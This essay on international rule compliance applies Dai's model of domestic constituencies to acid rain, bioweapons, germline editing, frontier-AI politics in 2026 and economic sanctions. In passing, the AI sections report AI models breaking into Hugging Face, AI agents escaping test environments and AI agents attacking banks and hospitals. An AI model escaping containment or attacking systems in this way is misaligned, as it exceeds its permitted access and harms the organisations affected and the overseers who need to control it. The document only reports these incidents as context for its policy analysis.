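At first, the government loses fewer votes by breaking its promise. Once an independent monitor raises the second group's chance of finding out to 70%, just above the 67.5% needed, the government loses fewer votes by complying, even though nobody has changed their opinion about pollution. But a monitor can only help a group use the leverage it already has. If only 50,000 votes depended on clean air, the government would still do better by breaking its promise, even if the group were certain to find out, because complying has an expected loss of 54,000 votes.

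The arithmetic leaves out much of Dai's model, in which each side also anticipates what the others will do, but it shows why elections don't always make a government more law-abiding. Elections make a government responsive to whichever groups have votes and information, and those groups may want it to break the rule.

Elections can also affect what a government signs. Battaglini and Harstad use a different model to show that leaders worried about re-election tend to negotiate environmental treaties that are both too ambitious and too weak. The treaties promise more than the leaders would otherwise have promised, and governments may not implement them in full. Battaglini and Harstad offer some preliminary evidence for this, and if they are right, voters who approve of a government signing a treaty may not check whether it complies.

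### The acid rain agreement

Dai illustrates her argument with acid rain in Europe. Sulphur from burning coal and oil can travel a long way, so one country's chimneys damage another country's lakes and forests. In 1985, twenty-one countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. According to the *Introduction* to Dai's book *International Institutions and National Policies* (2007), this promise should have been hard to keep because the costs were large and immediate, while the benefits were spread over many countries. Each government therefore had a reason to leave the work to others.

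There was not much checking either. The official monitoring programme measured overall pollution but did not verify any one country's cuts. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, adds that the treaty organisation relied on governments' own reports and did not try to correct misleading ones, although environmental groups began looking for inconsistencies in the Greek and Soviet reports. Most of the countries nevertheless reported meeting the target, and some reported much deeper cuts.

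Fear of retaliation can't easily explain this, because other governments lacked reliable information about who was cheating. It also doesn't explain why parties to the same agreement complied to different degrees. Dai (2007), in *Compliance mechanisms*, looks instead at who gains and loses within each country. On this account, a government should do more where the people who want cleaner air have more leverage and are better informed. West Germany fits this account well. It resisted international limits until 1982, when reports of dying forests had alarmed the public, and then became one of the strongest supporters of limits. The Greens entered its parliament the following year.

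Many countries might have cut their sulphur anyway. Ten had already beaten the target by 1985, according to *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities* (Forster, 2010), a student paper that draws on earlier research. The members' total emissions fell about as fast before the agreement as after it. A country that switches from coal to nuclear power or gas emits less sulphur whether or not it has signed an agreement, and industrial output in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989.

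A more favourable analysis, published by the London School of Economics, compares actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been if countries had not ratified the 1985 agreement and two later ones on other pollutants. It finds that the agreements led to sizeable reductions. This is a better test than looking for a break in the trend, because countries tend to make the cheapest cuts first and the decline might have slowed without the agreement.

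Neither result shows that domestic groups were the cause. The ten early countries could support Dai's model if pressure at home had already made their governments act, but then those groups would hardly have needed an international agreement. The acid rain case plausibly illustrates the model but falls well short of proving it.

### How domestic groups use a treaty

Groups that want a rule kept can often do more once their government has ratified a treaty. Simmons makes this argument about human rights treaties, which foreign governments are especially unlikely to enforce. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to close their markets in return, but no government will mistreat its own citizens because another government has mistreated theirs. The people with the most to gain from a human rights treaty live in the country that signed it, and Simmons describes three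 ways the treaty can help them.

First, a treaty can change the political agenda. A government may sympathise with a ban on child soldiers but have other priorities. Once other countries have drafted such a ban and opened it for ratification, the government's silence starts to look like opposition. Simmons expects this effect to be greatest in presidential systems, where the president has less control than a prime minister over what the legislature debates but can still present it with a treaty. The effect is limited to governments that are already fairly willing.

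Lawyers can also use a treaty in court. In the Netherlands, a treaty overrides any conflicting statute. Israel's Supreme Court ruled that certain interrogation methods violated the Convention against Torture. The Israeli parliament could still authorise them, but it would have had to do so openly and take the criticism. This route requires independent judges, and people who know their rights and can afford to sue. Even a clear victory may achieve little if officials ignore it. Gerald Rosenberg, an American political scientist, argues that the US civil rights movement was succeeding anyway and owed little to its court victories. His critics reply that lawsuits helped the movement organise and explain its demands, and that even a defeat in court can be useful publicity.

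Simmons thinks a treaty's greatest effect is on whether people campaign at all. She treats a person's willingness to campaign as the value they place on a right multiplied by their chance of getting it. A treaty can increase both. It may introduce people to a right they had not thought of as theirs, and a government finds it awkward to dismiss a demand it has accepted in law. Willingness to campaign is low in a stable democracy, where most people already have the right, and in a harsh dictatorship, where campaigning is hopeless. Simmons finds the largest improvements in the many countries between the two.

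Campaigners can also use the reporting process. Japan's first report to the UN Human Rights Committee, in 1980, was vague. Twelve Japanese organisations obtained the second forty days before the government submitted it in 1987, and published their own reports in reply, according to Dai.

People at home can more easily hold a government to a treaty when it promises something to identifiable people. A woman who loses a job because of her sex knows she has a grievance, and may find a lawyer who can name the article that protects her. Many international rules instead protect the public in general. Soft law, which includes most AI agreements, also gives courts little to enforce.

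### Opponents organise too

Stephen Chaudoin, another political scientist, objects that people who benefit from breaking a rule will also react when an international body criticises their government. In the model from his working paper, as summarised by Duck of Minerva, an international institution first decides whether to announce that a government is breaking a rule. Then a group that favours compliance and a group that opposes it each choose how hard to fight, and the government's decision depends on their relative effort. Chaudoin concludes that the announcement helps most when the two groups are about equally strong, because a dominant pro-compliance group doesn't need the help and a very weak one will probably lose anyway.

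Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of compliance equals supporters' share of the total effort on both sides, and that an announcement raises supporters' effort by 20% while opponents' effort stays the same.

| Supporters' effort | Opponents' effort | Chance of compliance before | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 12% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 55% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 92% |

If the opponents also try 20% harder, nothing changes in any of the three cases. If they increase their effort by more than that, the announcement does harm.

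Kenya's 2013 election had some of these features. The International Criminal Court had charged two leading politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over the violence that followed the 2007 election. They had been on opposite sides of that violence, but the charges gave them a shared interest in defying the court, which led them to form the alliance that put Kenyatta in power. The charges also turned some Kenyans against him. His vote was close to what earlier polls implied in regions where he had been very popular or very unpopular, but he lost considerable support where he had been moderately popular, as the model would predict.

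One reader of the blog replied that Chaudoin should start before a country joins an agreement, when the groups that benefit from existing policy are usually well organised and those who would gain from a change are not. On this view, membership can lead the groups that want change to work much harder, while their opponents add only a little effort. The blogger answered that groups don't defend a policy as hard as they can when nobody is attacking it. Which of them is right will depend on the industry. An industry that has lobbied hard for decades may have little left to add, but a young and rich one could easily spend more.

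### Who notices a violation?

Information is half of Dai's model, but people cannot always get it. In her 2002 article, Dai asks who can detect a violation and who will then report it. The answer depends on whether the victims can tell that something has happened to them and who did it, and on whether their own government wants to protect them.

| | Victims can easily detect a violation | Victims cannot easily detect it |
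|---|---|---|
| Their government wants to protect them | Firms notice and their governments complain, as in trade | An international organisation inspects, as with nuclear weapons |
| Their government has little wish to, or mixed interests | Victims and campaigning groups report it, as in human rights | Campaigning groups do most of the work, as with many environmental agreements |

When a country secretly builds a nuclear weapon, people in other countries notice no effect, and its own citizens rarely know about it. South Africa kept its nuclear programme largely out of public view for some twenty years. Dai argues that this is why governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency the money and authority to inspect nuclear sites, something they have not done for most environmental agreements. Environmental groups fill part of that gap, as when Greenpeace caught Russia dumping nuclear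 waste in the Sea of Japan, but they do not monitor every country all the time.

People sometimes say that a dangerous technology "has no constituency". They may mean that few people would lose from a ban, which makes agreement easy, or that few people would notice or punish a violation, which makes compliance fragile. These two situations can look the same when governments sign.

### Bans that cost very little

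The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a good example of an agreement that required little sacrifice. A Chinese manufacturer was already advertising a blinding laser weapon, and the US Army was close to producing a laser that could damage eyes. But neither country's forces depended on them, and the Pentagon cancelled the American programme that autumn. The protocol prohibits only lasers designed to blind people permanently. It still allows the lasers that armies really wanted, which measure distance and guide weapons, even if these blind somebody by accident.

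Governments gave up even less by joining the convention on environmental modification, which opened for signature in 1977, because no industry depended on weather weapons and no army had a reliable one. The convention forbids countries to use techniques such as rainmaking as weapons against one another if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The United States had seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail from 1967 to 1972 to make the road impassable, but it was never clear how much extra rain this produced.

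A country that broke this convention might well get away with it. Proving that a foreign power had caused a drought would be very hard, and the convention has no inspectors. This has mattered little because governments have had so little to gain from cheating. If somebody learned to steer storms, however, the same text would offer hardly any protection. Violations of the laser protocol would be somewhat easier to prove, since soldiers blinded in a battle would know what had happened and roughly who had done it.

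### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention looked like another agreement that required little sacrifice, at least in Washington. President Nixon had ended American work on germ weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

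Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth having. They joined the convention banning them and then expanded their programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

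Some Soviet citizens knew a great deal. Thousands of scientists worked on the weapons, and two pathologists in Sverdlovsk hid tissue samples that later helped establish how the victims had died. But these people could not vote the government out, sue it or tell a free newspaper. Dai's model is about elections, so it applies only loosely to one-party states, where leaders may worry more about the army or other officials than about voters. The Soviet army supported the weapons program.

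The convention also doesn't fit Dai's theory of monitoring well. Foreign governments were the potential victims, they wanted to protect themselves, and they could not easily detect a violation. By her reasoning they should have created an international inspectorate, as they did for nuclear weapons. They didn't, partly because the Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections in general, and partly because germs are harder to track than uranium, since a small laboratory can grow them and the same equipment makes vaccines.

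Domestic politics later played a part. Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against intrusive inspections, and very few voters were asking for them. When few people would punish a government for breaking a rule, there may also be few who demand inspections.

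### Scientists in place of voters

A profession can sometimes press a government to keep an international rule when voters do not. Human germline editing changes the genes of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that any resulting child could pass on. Few people choose a government over this issue, and the people it would affect most have not been born. Scientists have stronger reasons to care because, apart from any ethical objections, a scandal could discredit their field and bring restrictions on work unrelated to embryos. At an international summit in Washington in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies using germline editing until the safety problems had been solved and there was broad agreement in society.

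In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly signed a statement condemning the experiment. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. China's 2003 guidelines had already ruled out such pregnancies but carried no serious penalty. In 2021, China made implanting an edited human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

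The Chinese government acted without pressure from voters. It wanted other countries to respect Chinese science, and the scientists it relied on to earn that respect were among those complaining. Foreign criticism probably helped, because it supported what many Chinese researchers were already saying and was hard to present as an attack on the nation.

The profession was much better at punishing the experiment than at preventing it. Several American scientists had heard about He's plans beforehand, and some advised him against going ahead, but none raised a public alarm. The government also gave up very little by punishing him, since edited babies had no military value and supported no important industry. Germline editing is therefore partly another easy ban, and it is hard to say how much the scientists' disapproval would have achieved against a powerful opponent. People with private money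 can also ignore a profession's disapproval more easily. In 2025, American start-ups began raising private funds for research on editing embryos.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) emphasises the role of expert communities with shared norms in governing new technologies. Vermeer suggests that an approach like that used for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but could do great harm. For this to work, AI researchers would have to agree on what is unacceptable about as much as geneticists did in 2018, and be willing to say so when their employer is responsible.

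### Pressure from abroad without local allies

When nobody at home will punish a government for breaking an international rule, people abroad have to find the violation themselves, because no local newspaper or lobby will report it to them. Then they have to penalize the government. Nuclear inspectors look for violations, but nobody did this for biological weapons, so foreign governments had to wait for a defector to reveal them.

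Foreign pressure is also likely to work less well in such a country, which may be where it is most needed. The American ratings on human trafficking probably changed laws partly because local groups and officials could use them. In Chaudoin's model, a message from abroad achieves little if hardly anyone in the country supports the rule, and it may only provoke the rule's opponents.

Outsiders can try to strengthen their existing allies. The International Labour Organization gives workers and employers seats beside governments on the committee that reviews compliance, so someone who knows the facts is likely to object to a misleading report. Dai thinks this helps to explain why governments had submitted over 80% of the reports due in every year of the organization's existence except during the Second World War. Similar seats for scientists or independent evaluators would give them a formal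 way to challenge their own government, but would not stop that government from punishing them for it.

Economic leverage might even create domestic support for a rule that has none. A company that would lose foreign customers whenever its government broke the rule would have a reason to want it kept, whatever the company thought of the rule. But the company might instead ask its government for protection or retaliation, and other firms might profit from the lost trade. A threat of trade measures is more likely to create support for the rule if the companies it would hurt have influence with their government and believe that compliance would end the threat.

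## Who wants limits on frontier AI, and who opposes them?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said so, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control.

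By Dai's reasoning, these people could hold their government to an international rule only if they cared enough to vote on it and could tell when the government broke it. Some much smaller groups know far more about frontier AI, and some have a lot of money. China has no competitive national elections, and most other countries have no frontier developer to restrict, so different groups matter there.

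### American voters

Americans were already worried before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who held that view in February at 63%. Pew also counted people who were not sure, so the two polls aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the summer's incidents made concern more widespread, though the incidents may have made it more intense.

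Concern about AI is common in both parties, although about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of respondents, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

People agree much less about what to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most also want the United States to develop it faster than China does. They can have both only if China slows down too, which is a fair argument for an international agreement. But a politician can just as easily use the desire to outpace China to oppose any limit, as President Trump does.

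Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, so people who want limits have no obvious party to support.

It is unclear how much AI affects the way people vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that, after the November 2026 midterm elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The two polls probably measured different things, since a voter who cares most about prices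 can still count AI as a major factor, particularly if a new data centre might raise the electricity bill. Buchanan's figure is probably the better guide for a government deciding whether to keep an unpopular promise about training runs, because few people would change their vote over AI alone.

### The campaign against data centres

Opponents of data centres are the best-organised popular movement connected with AI. In November, they won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group Data Center Resistance says technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure comes from one side of the dispute, but the companies clearly did not lose for lack of money.

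Most of these campaigners are not asking for safer models. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their own communities. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports the reasons people gave in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry.

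The movement has also done little so far to slow construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts more than 300 local bans nationwide, which have delayed only three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. A developer turned away by one town can build in another, and OpenAI and Anthropic are also looking for much smaller sites.

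### Money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, tried to influence AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards, which would apply to AI companies such as Anthropic. Its affiliate Public First Action is the best-funded political group in favour of regulation. It raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

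*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted regulation.

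The industry's spending had less effect in the autumn. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed election records and found that by late October the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

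The industry keeps some influence even when it loses elections. Many of the candidates it supported were in safe seats and will be in Congress anyway. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explained in February that Leading the Future's advertisements were designed to avoid AI and talk about topics such as immigration instead. A legislator who wins with such help may feel some obligation to the industry without having promised voters anything about AI.

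### Company leaders and staff

The industry is split. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

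The statement does not call for a slowdown now. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that this let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. It also means the signatories have not agreed on when to slow down or by how much. As with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, some of them may object once a specific limit is proposed.

These employees could be unusually powerful for their numbers, because they know what happens inside the laboratories and the most senior ones would be hard to replace. But they depend on the companies for their jobs and often hold shares in them. A slowdown that applied to every company would hurt them much less than one that applied only to their own, which helps explain why they want an international effort.

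Several chief executives have taken similar positions. Altman said in July that companies might have to pace development. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an international standards body, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. Sceptics question how much regulation these executives really want. Nick Penniman, head of the political reform group Issue One, summarised the message of some industry leaders as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

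OpenAI's conduct partly supports the sceptics. Its chief executive talks about pacing and its chief scientist signed the staff statement, but its president helps fund a campaign for light regulation. Musk agreed with Amodei's September call to slow down, but according to Capital B he spent $474 million on the midterms, backing Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates. Much of that money presumably had nothing to do with AI, but it helped the party whose leader most firmly opposes a slowdown.

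The administration has also made it risky for companies to limit how the government uses their AI. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 presidential memorandum that orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly impose such limits. The armed forces and intelligence agencies want the most capable models available, so an international limit on frontier development would have to overcome their objections as well as the industry's.

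### The proposed ban in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

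MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. The bill's supporters are thus an American constituency for a specific international rule backed by economic leverage. They include a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

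Few members of Congress support a ban on artificial superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass, since legislators had failed to agree on much milder measures. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats did well in November and now have an electoral reason to regulate AI, but most of their voters object to nearby data centers rather than to frontier AI itself. More modest rules have broader support. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight after AI agents had escaped from test environments.

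Mike Johnson, then Speaker of the House, said in the same month that a moratorium would give China the advantage and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the danger of AI taking over "a hoax".

### China

Chinese leaders need the cooperation of officials, scientists and companies, and they worry about public unrest. A constituency in China is therefore a group that leaders depend on or fear and that can make its views known to them. Such a group may have influence even if it cannot criticise the government in public.

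Less is known about what ordinary Chinese people think. International surveys have usually found them much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and some people may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. The question was also about products, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would view limits on frontier models.

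Two days after Amodei's appeal in September, the Chinese government rejected the American calls for a slowdown. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), in the state-backed Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. There is some basis for this suspicion, since the American calls for a slowdown came together with calls for tighter curbs on Chinese developers, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

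But Beijing does not deny that AI could escape human control. A day after his first remarks, Guo said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards against this, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Chinese regulators had just published a new version of their AI safety framework, which calls for monitoring whether the technology is moving beyond human control. They are also working on a comprehensive AI law.

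Senior Chinese scientists take a similar position. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the limit on self-improvement that Chinese and Western scientists jointly proposed in 2024. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* also reports that Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked research institute, called for mandatory incident reporting. Narrow rules on self-improvement or incident reporting therefore have some support among people Beijing listens to, but a general slowdown has almost none.

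Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slowdown, according to Mint. Their companies are trying to catch up with American ones, and the government counts on them for economic growth and national power. A company that opposed a safety rule could probably make an effective case to officials if it presented the rule as an American idea.

If the government itself broke an international rule, none of these groups would be well placed to object. Scientists could advise against it in private, as their American colleagues did with He Jiankui. But a researcher who discovered a secret state project would have to report it to the state running it.

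### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments give up very little by agreeing to limits on frontier AI. Kenya, which endorsed the Call for Control, has no leading developer that would have to delay a model or pay for more tests. A government in this position can support strict rules without facing domestic opposition. It could still be harmed later if the rules make advanced models more expensive or keep them out of the country.

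Many of these governments care more about getting the technology. The UN's consultation also suggests this, since only governments put capacity-building first and most other groups chose safety. Tanner and colleagues note that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. Governments' efforts since then fit this result. In July, Rwanda's president helped launch a commission of about 44 members, including several heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. The commission prioritised the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

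The consultation doesn't show that citizens in poorer countries want safety first while their governments ignore them. The other groups were organisations that chose to write in, and companies, researchers and campaigners are not a representative sample of the public. The published ranking also groups rich and poor governments together. Capacity-building can include safety, since a country needs trained people to judge a model or respond to an attack.

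Even so, a government that hopes to get chips or cheap models from the United States or China will hesitate to accuse either of breaking a rule. Few people at home would notice if it kept quiet. Banks and hospitals that AI agents have attacked would notice, but they would want compensation and better defences at least as much as a limit on training.

### Does frontier AI lack a constituency?

Several domestic groups have a stake in frontier AI, and they differ mostly in how much they know and what they want.

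| Group | Size | Organisation | Information about frontier development | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American voters worried about AI | Nearly two-thirds of adults | Weak | Low | Potentially great, but few vote on AI alone |
| Opponents of data centres | Majorities in many places | Strong locally | Low, though they can see the buildings | Strong over local permits |
| Company staff who favour pacing | Over a thousand | Loose | Very high | Moderate, since they depend on employers |
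| American companies and investors who want light rules | Small | Strong | High | Strong in Washington, weaker with voters |
| Supporters of a superintelligence ban in Congress | Small | Moderate | Limited to what companies disclose | Weak so far |
| Chinese scientists | Small | Through official bodies | High, but with little access to company records | Advisory |
| Chinese AI companies | Small | Close to the state | High | Considerable |
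| Governments without developers | Most countries | Loose | Low | Weak over Washington and Beijing |

The case that AI has plenty of constituencies rests on public concern about jobs, children, data centres and access. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Parents have already had some success internationally, with G7 leaders calling in June 2026 for AI systems suited to the age of their users and for coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. People who care about these issues notice when something goes wrong and can punish a government.

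But governments and companies can meet nearly all of these demands without restricting frontier development. Technology companies can promise to pay for their own electricity, as Trump has asked them to, and change how their chatbots talk to children. Governments can retrain workers or negotiate chip shipments. A company could still skip a safety test on its most capable model, and the groups that had won these concessions would have little reason to object.

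People who live near a data centre can see the building and hear its fans, but they can't see what anyone is training inside, so they probably wouldn't find out if a company broke a rule. The people most likely to notice are company staff, the evaluators whom some companies have let in, and a few researchers and campaigners. Almost all of them are American or European, and many need a company's permission to publish what they know.

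Popular concern could still help get a rule adopted. A legislator who won a seat by opposing data centres could vote for limits on frontier models at little political risk, because many voters would approve and few would object. Keeping the rule in place would be harder, because AI companies would continue lobbying for exceptions after the public lost interest.

Competitors could make up for part of this. A company that accepted a costly limit would not want its rivals to cheat, and it might hear about cheating from staff it hired from them. Exporters police trade rules in much the same way. This could work well between two companies in San Francisco, but it would work much less well between an American and a Chinese company, because few people move from one to the other and Beijing would have reason to treat any accusation as part of the competition.

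## When does economic pressure change another government's policy?

When a government faces little domestic pressure to keep a rule, foreign governments may try to make it comply by cutting off trade, aid or finance. Researchers disagree sharply about how often this works. The best-known study puts the success rate at about a third, but a critic who re-examined an earlier version of it put the rate at roughly one in twenty.

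### A third of the time, or hardly ever?

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to the threats that followed a coup in Ecuador in 2000. Because some cases had several targets or phases, they scored 204 episodes. They gave each episode two ratings from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender (the country applying the pressure) got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two ratings and counted 9 or more as a success, which requires at least a 3 on both scales. A complete victory to which sanctions made a minor contribution scores 8 and does not count as a success.

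Seventy episodes passed, or 34%.

| What the sender wanted | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| A change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| A weaker military opponent | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |

Calling some of these episodes successes is generous, because a score of 9 means only that the sender partly achieved its goal and sanctions made a modest contribution. Senders at least partly achieved their goals in 54% of episodes, so in about a fifth of all episodes the sender did fairly well but sanctions contributed little.

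Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went back over the 1990 edition of the same study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, if the sanctions or the threat of them came first, and if nothing else explained the concession better. The 40 cases then looked like this:

- In 18, force decided the outcome. Six targets lost a war, seven gave way to a military threat, and foreign-backed coups or assassinations removed five governments.
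- In eight, the target made no meaningful concession.
- Six were commercial disputes, mostly about compensation for property that the target had seized.
- Three were impossible to decide.
- Five were real successes.

The five successes mostly concerned small matters. The Soviet Union released six Britons accused of spying, Canada kept its embassy in Tel Aviv, and El Salvador kept three murderers in prison. South Korea gave up a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China. Pape also removed from the full list the cases that did not qualify as sanctions, which left 85 cases and a success rate of 6%.

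Part of the disagreement is about which cases to count. Pape leaves out blockades meant to weaken an army and disputes over trade and property, where a government only has to work out which choice makes it richer. Including the six commercial disputes would raise the number of successes only from five to nine, because two of them failed, and the argument about force matters much more.

Scholars disagree about how much sanctions helped end white minority rule in Rhodesia. The United Nations and Britain imposed them after 1965, and minority rule ended in 1979. Hufbauer and colleagues gave sanctions some of the credit. Pape credits the guerrillas, since the government coped with sanctions for ten years and weakened only once its opponents could operate from Mozambique. Some of Pape's coding is also doubtful. For example, he attributes the British and French withdrawal from Suez in 1956 to a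 Soviet nuclear threat, whereas many historians put more weight on Washington's refusal to support the pound.

In *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, Elliott, a member of the original team, later separated the cases by whether anyone had used military force. Sanctions succeeded in 35% of the episodes where they were the only measure and in 64% of those that also involved force. Leaving out the cases with force therefore hardly changes the overall success rate by the team's scoring. This doesn't settle the question, because the same team decided how much credit sanctions deserved, and Pape defines force more broadly.

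Both sides agree that sanctions work better for small demands than for large ones, and both leave open whether a government should use sanctions. David Baldwin, a political scientist who writes on economic statecraft, suspects that scholars who doubt sanctions and officials who keep imposing them are talking about different things. An official has to choose among options, and a one-in-three chance of success, or even a much smaller one, may be better than going to war or doing nothing.

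### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Counts of this kind also miss many of the threats that worked. Suppose a powerful country announces that it will punish anyone who starts a certain weapons programme, and that 100 governments would otherwise start one. (The numbers are invented.)

1. Seventy of them depend heavily on the powerful country and believe the warning, so they never start.
2. Thirty start. The powerful country threatens each of them directly, and fifteen stop.
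3. The remaining fifteen carry on and come under sanctions. Three eventually give in.

| Which governments a researcher counts | Number | Gave way | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those under sanctions | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Those that received a direct threat | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All that would otherwise have started | 100 | 88 | 88% |

The fifteen governments under sanctions are those that wanted the weapon most or needed the powerful country least, so their stubbornness is a poor guide to how the warning affected other governments. But a government that quietly drops the idea leaves little evidence, so enthusiasts for sanctions could claim as many such cases as they liked, including governments that may never have wanted the weapon.

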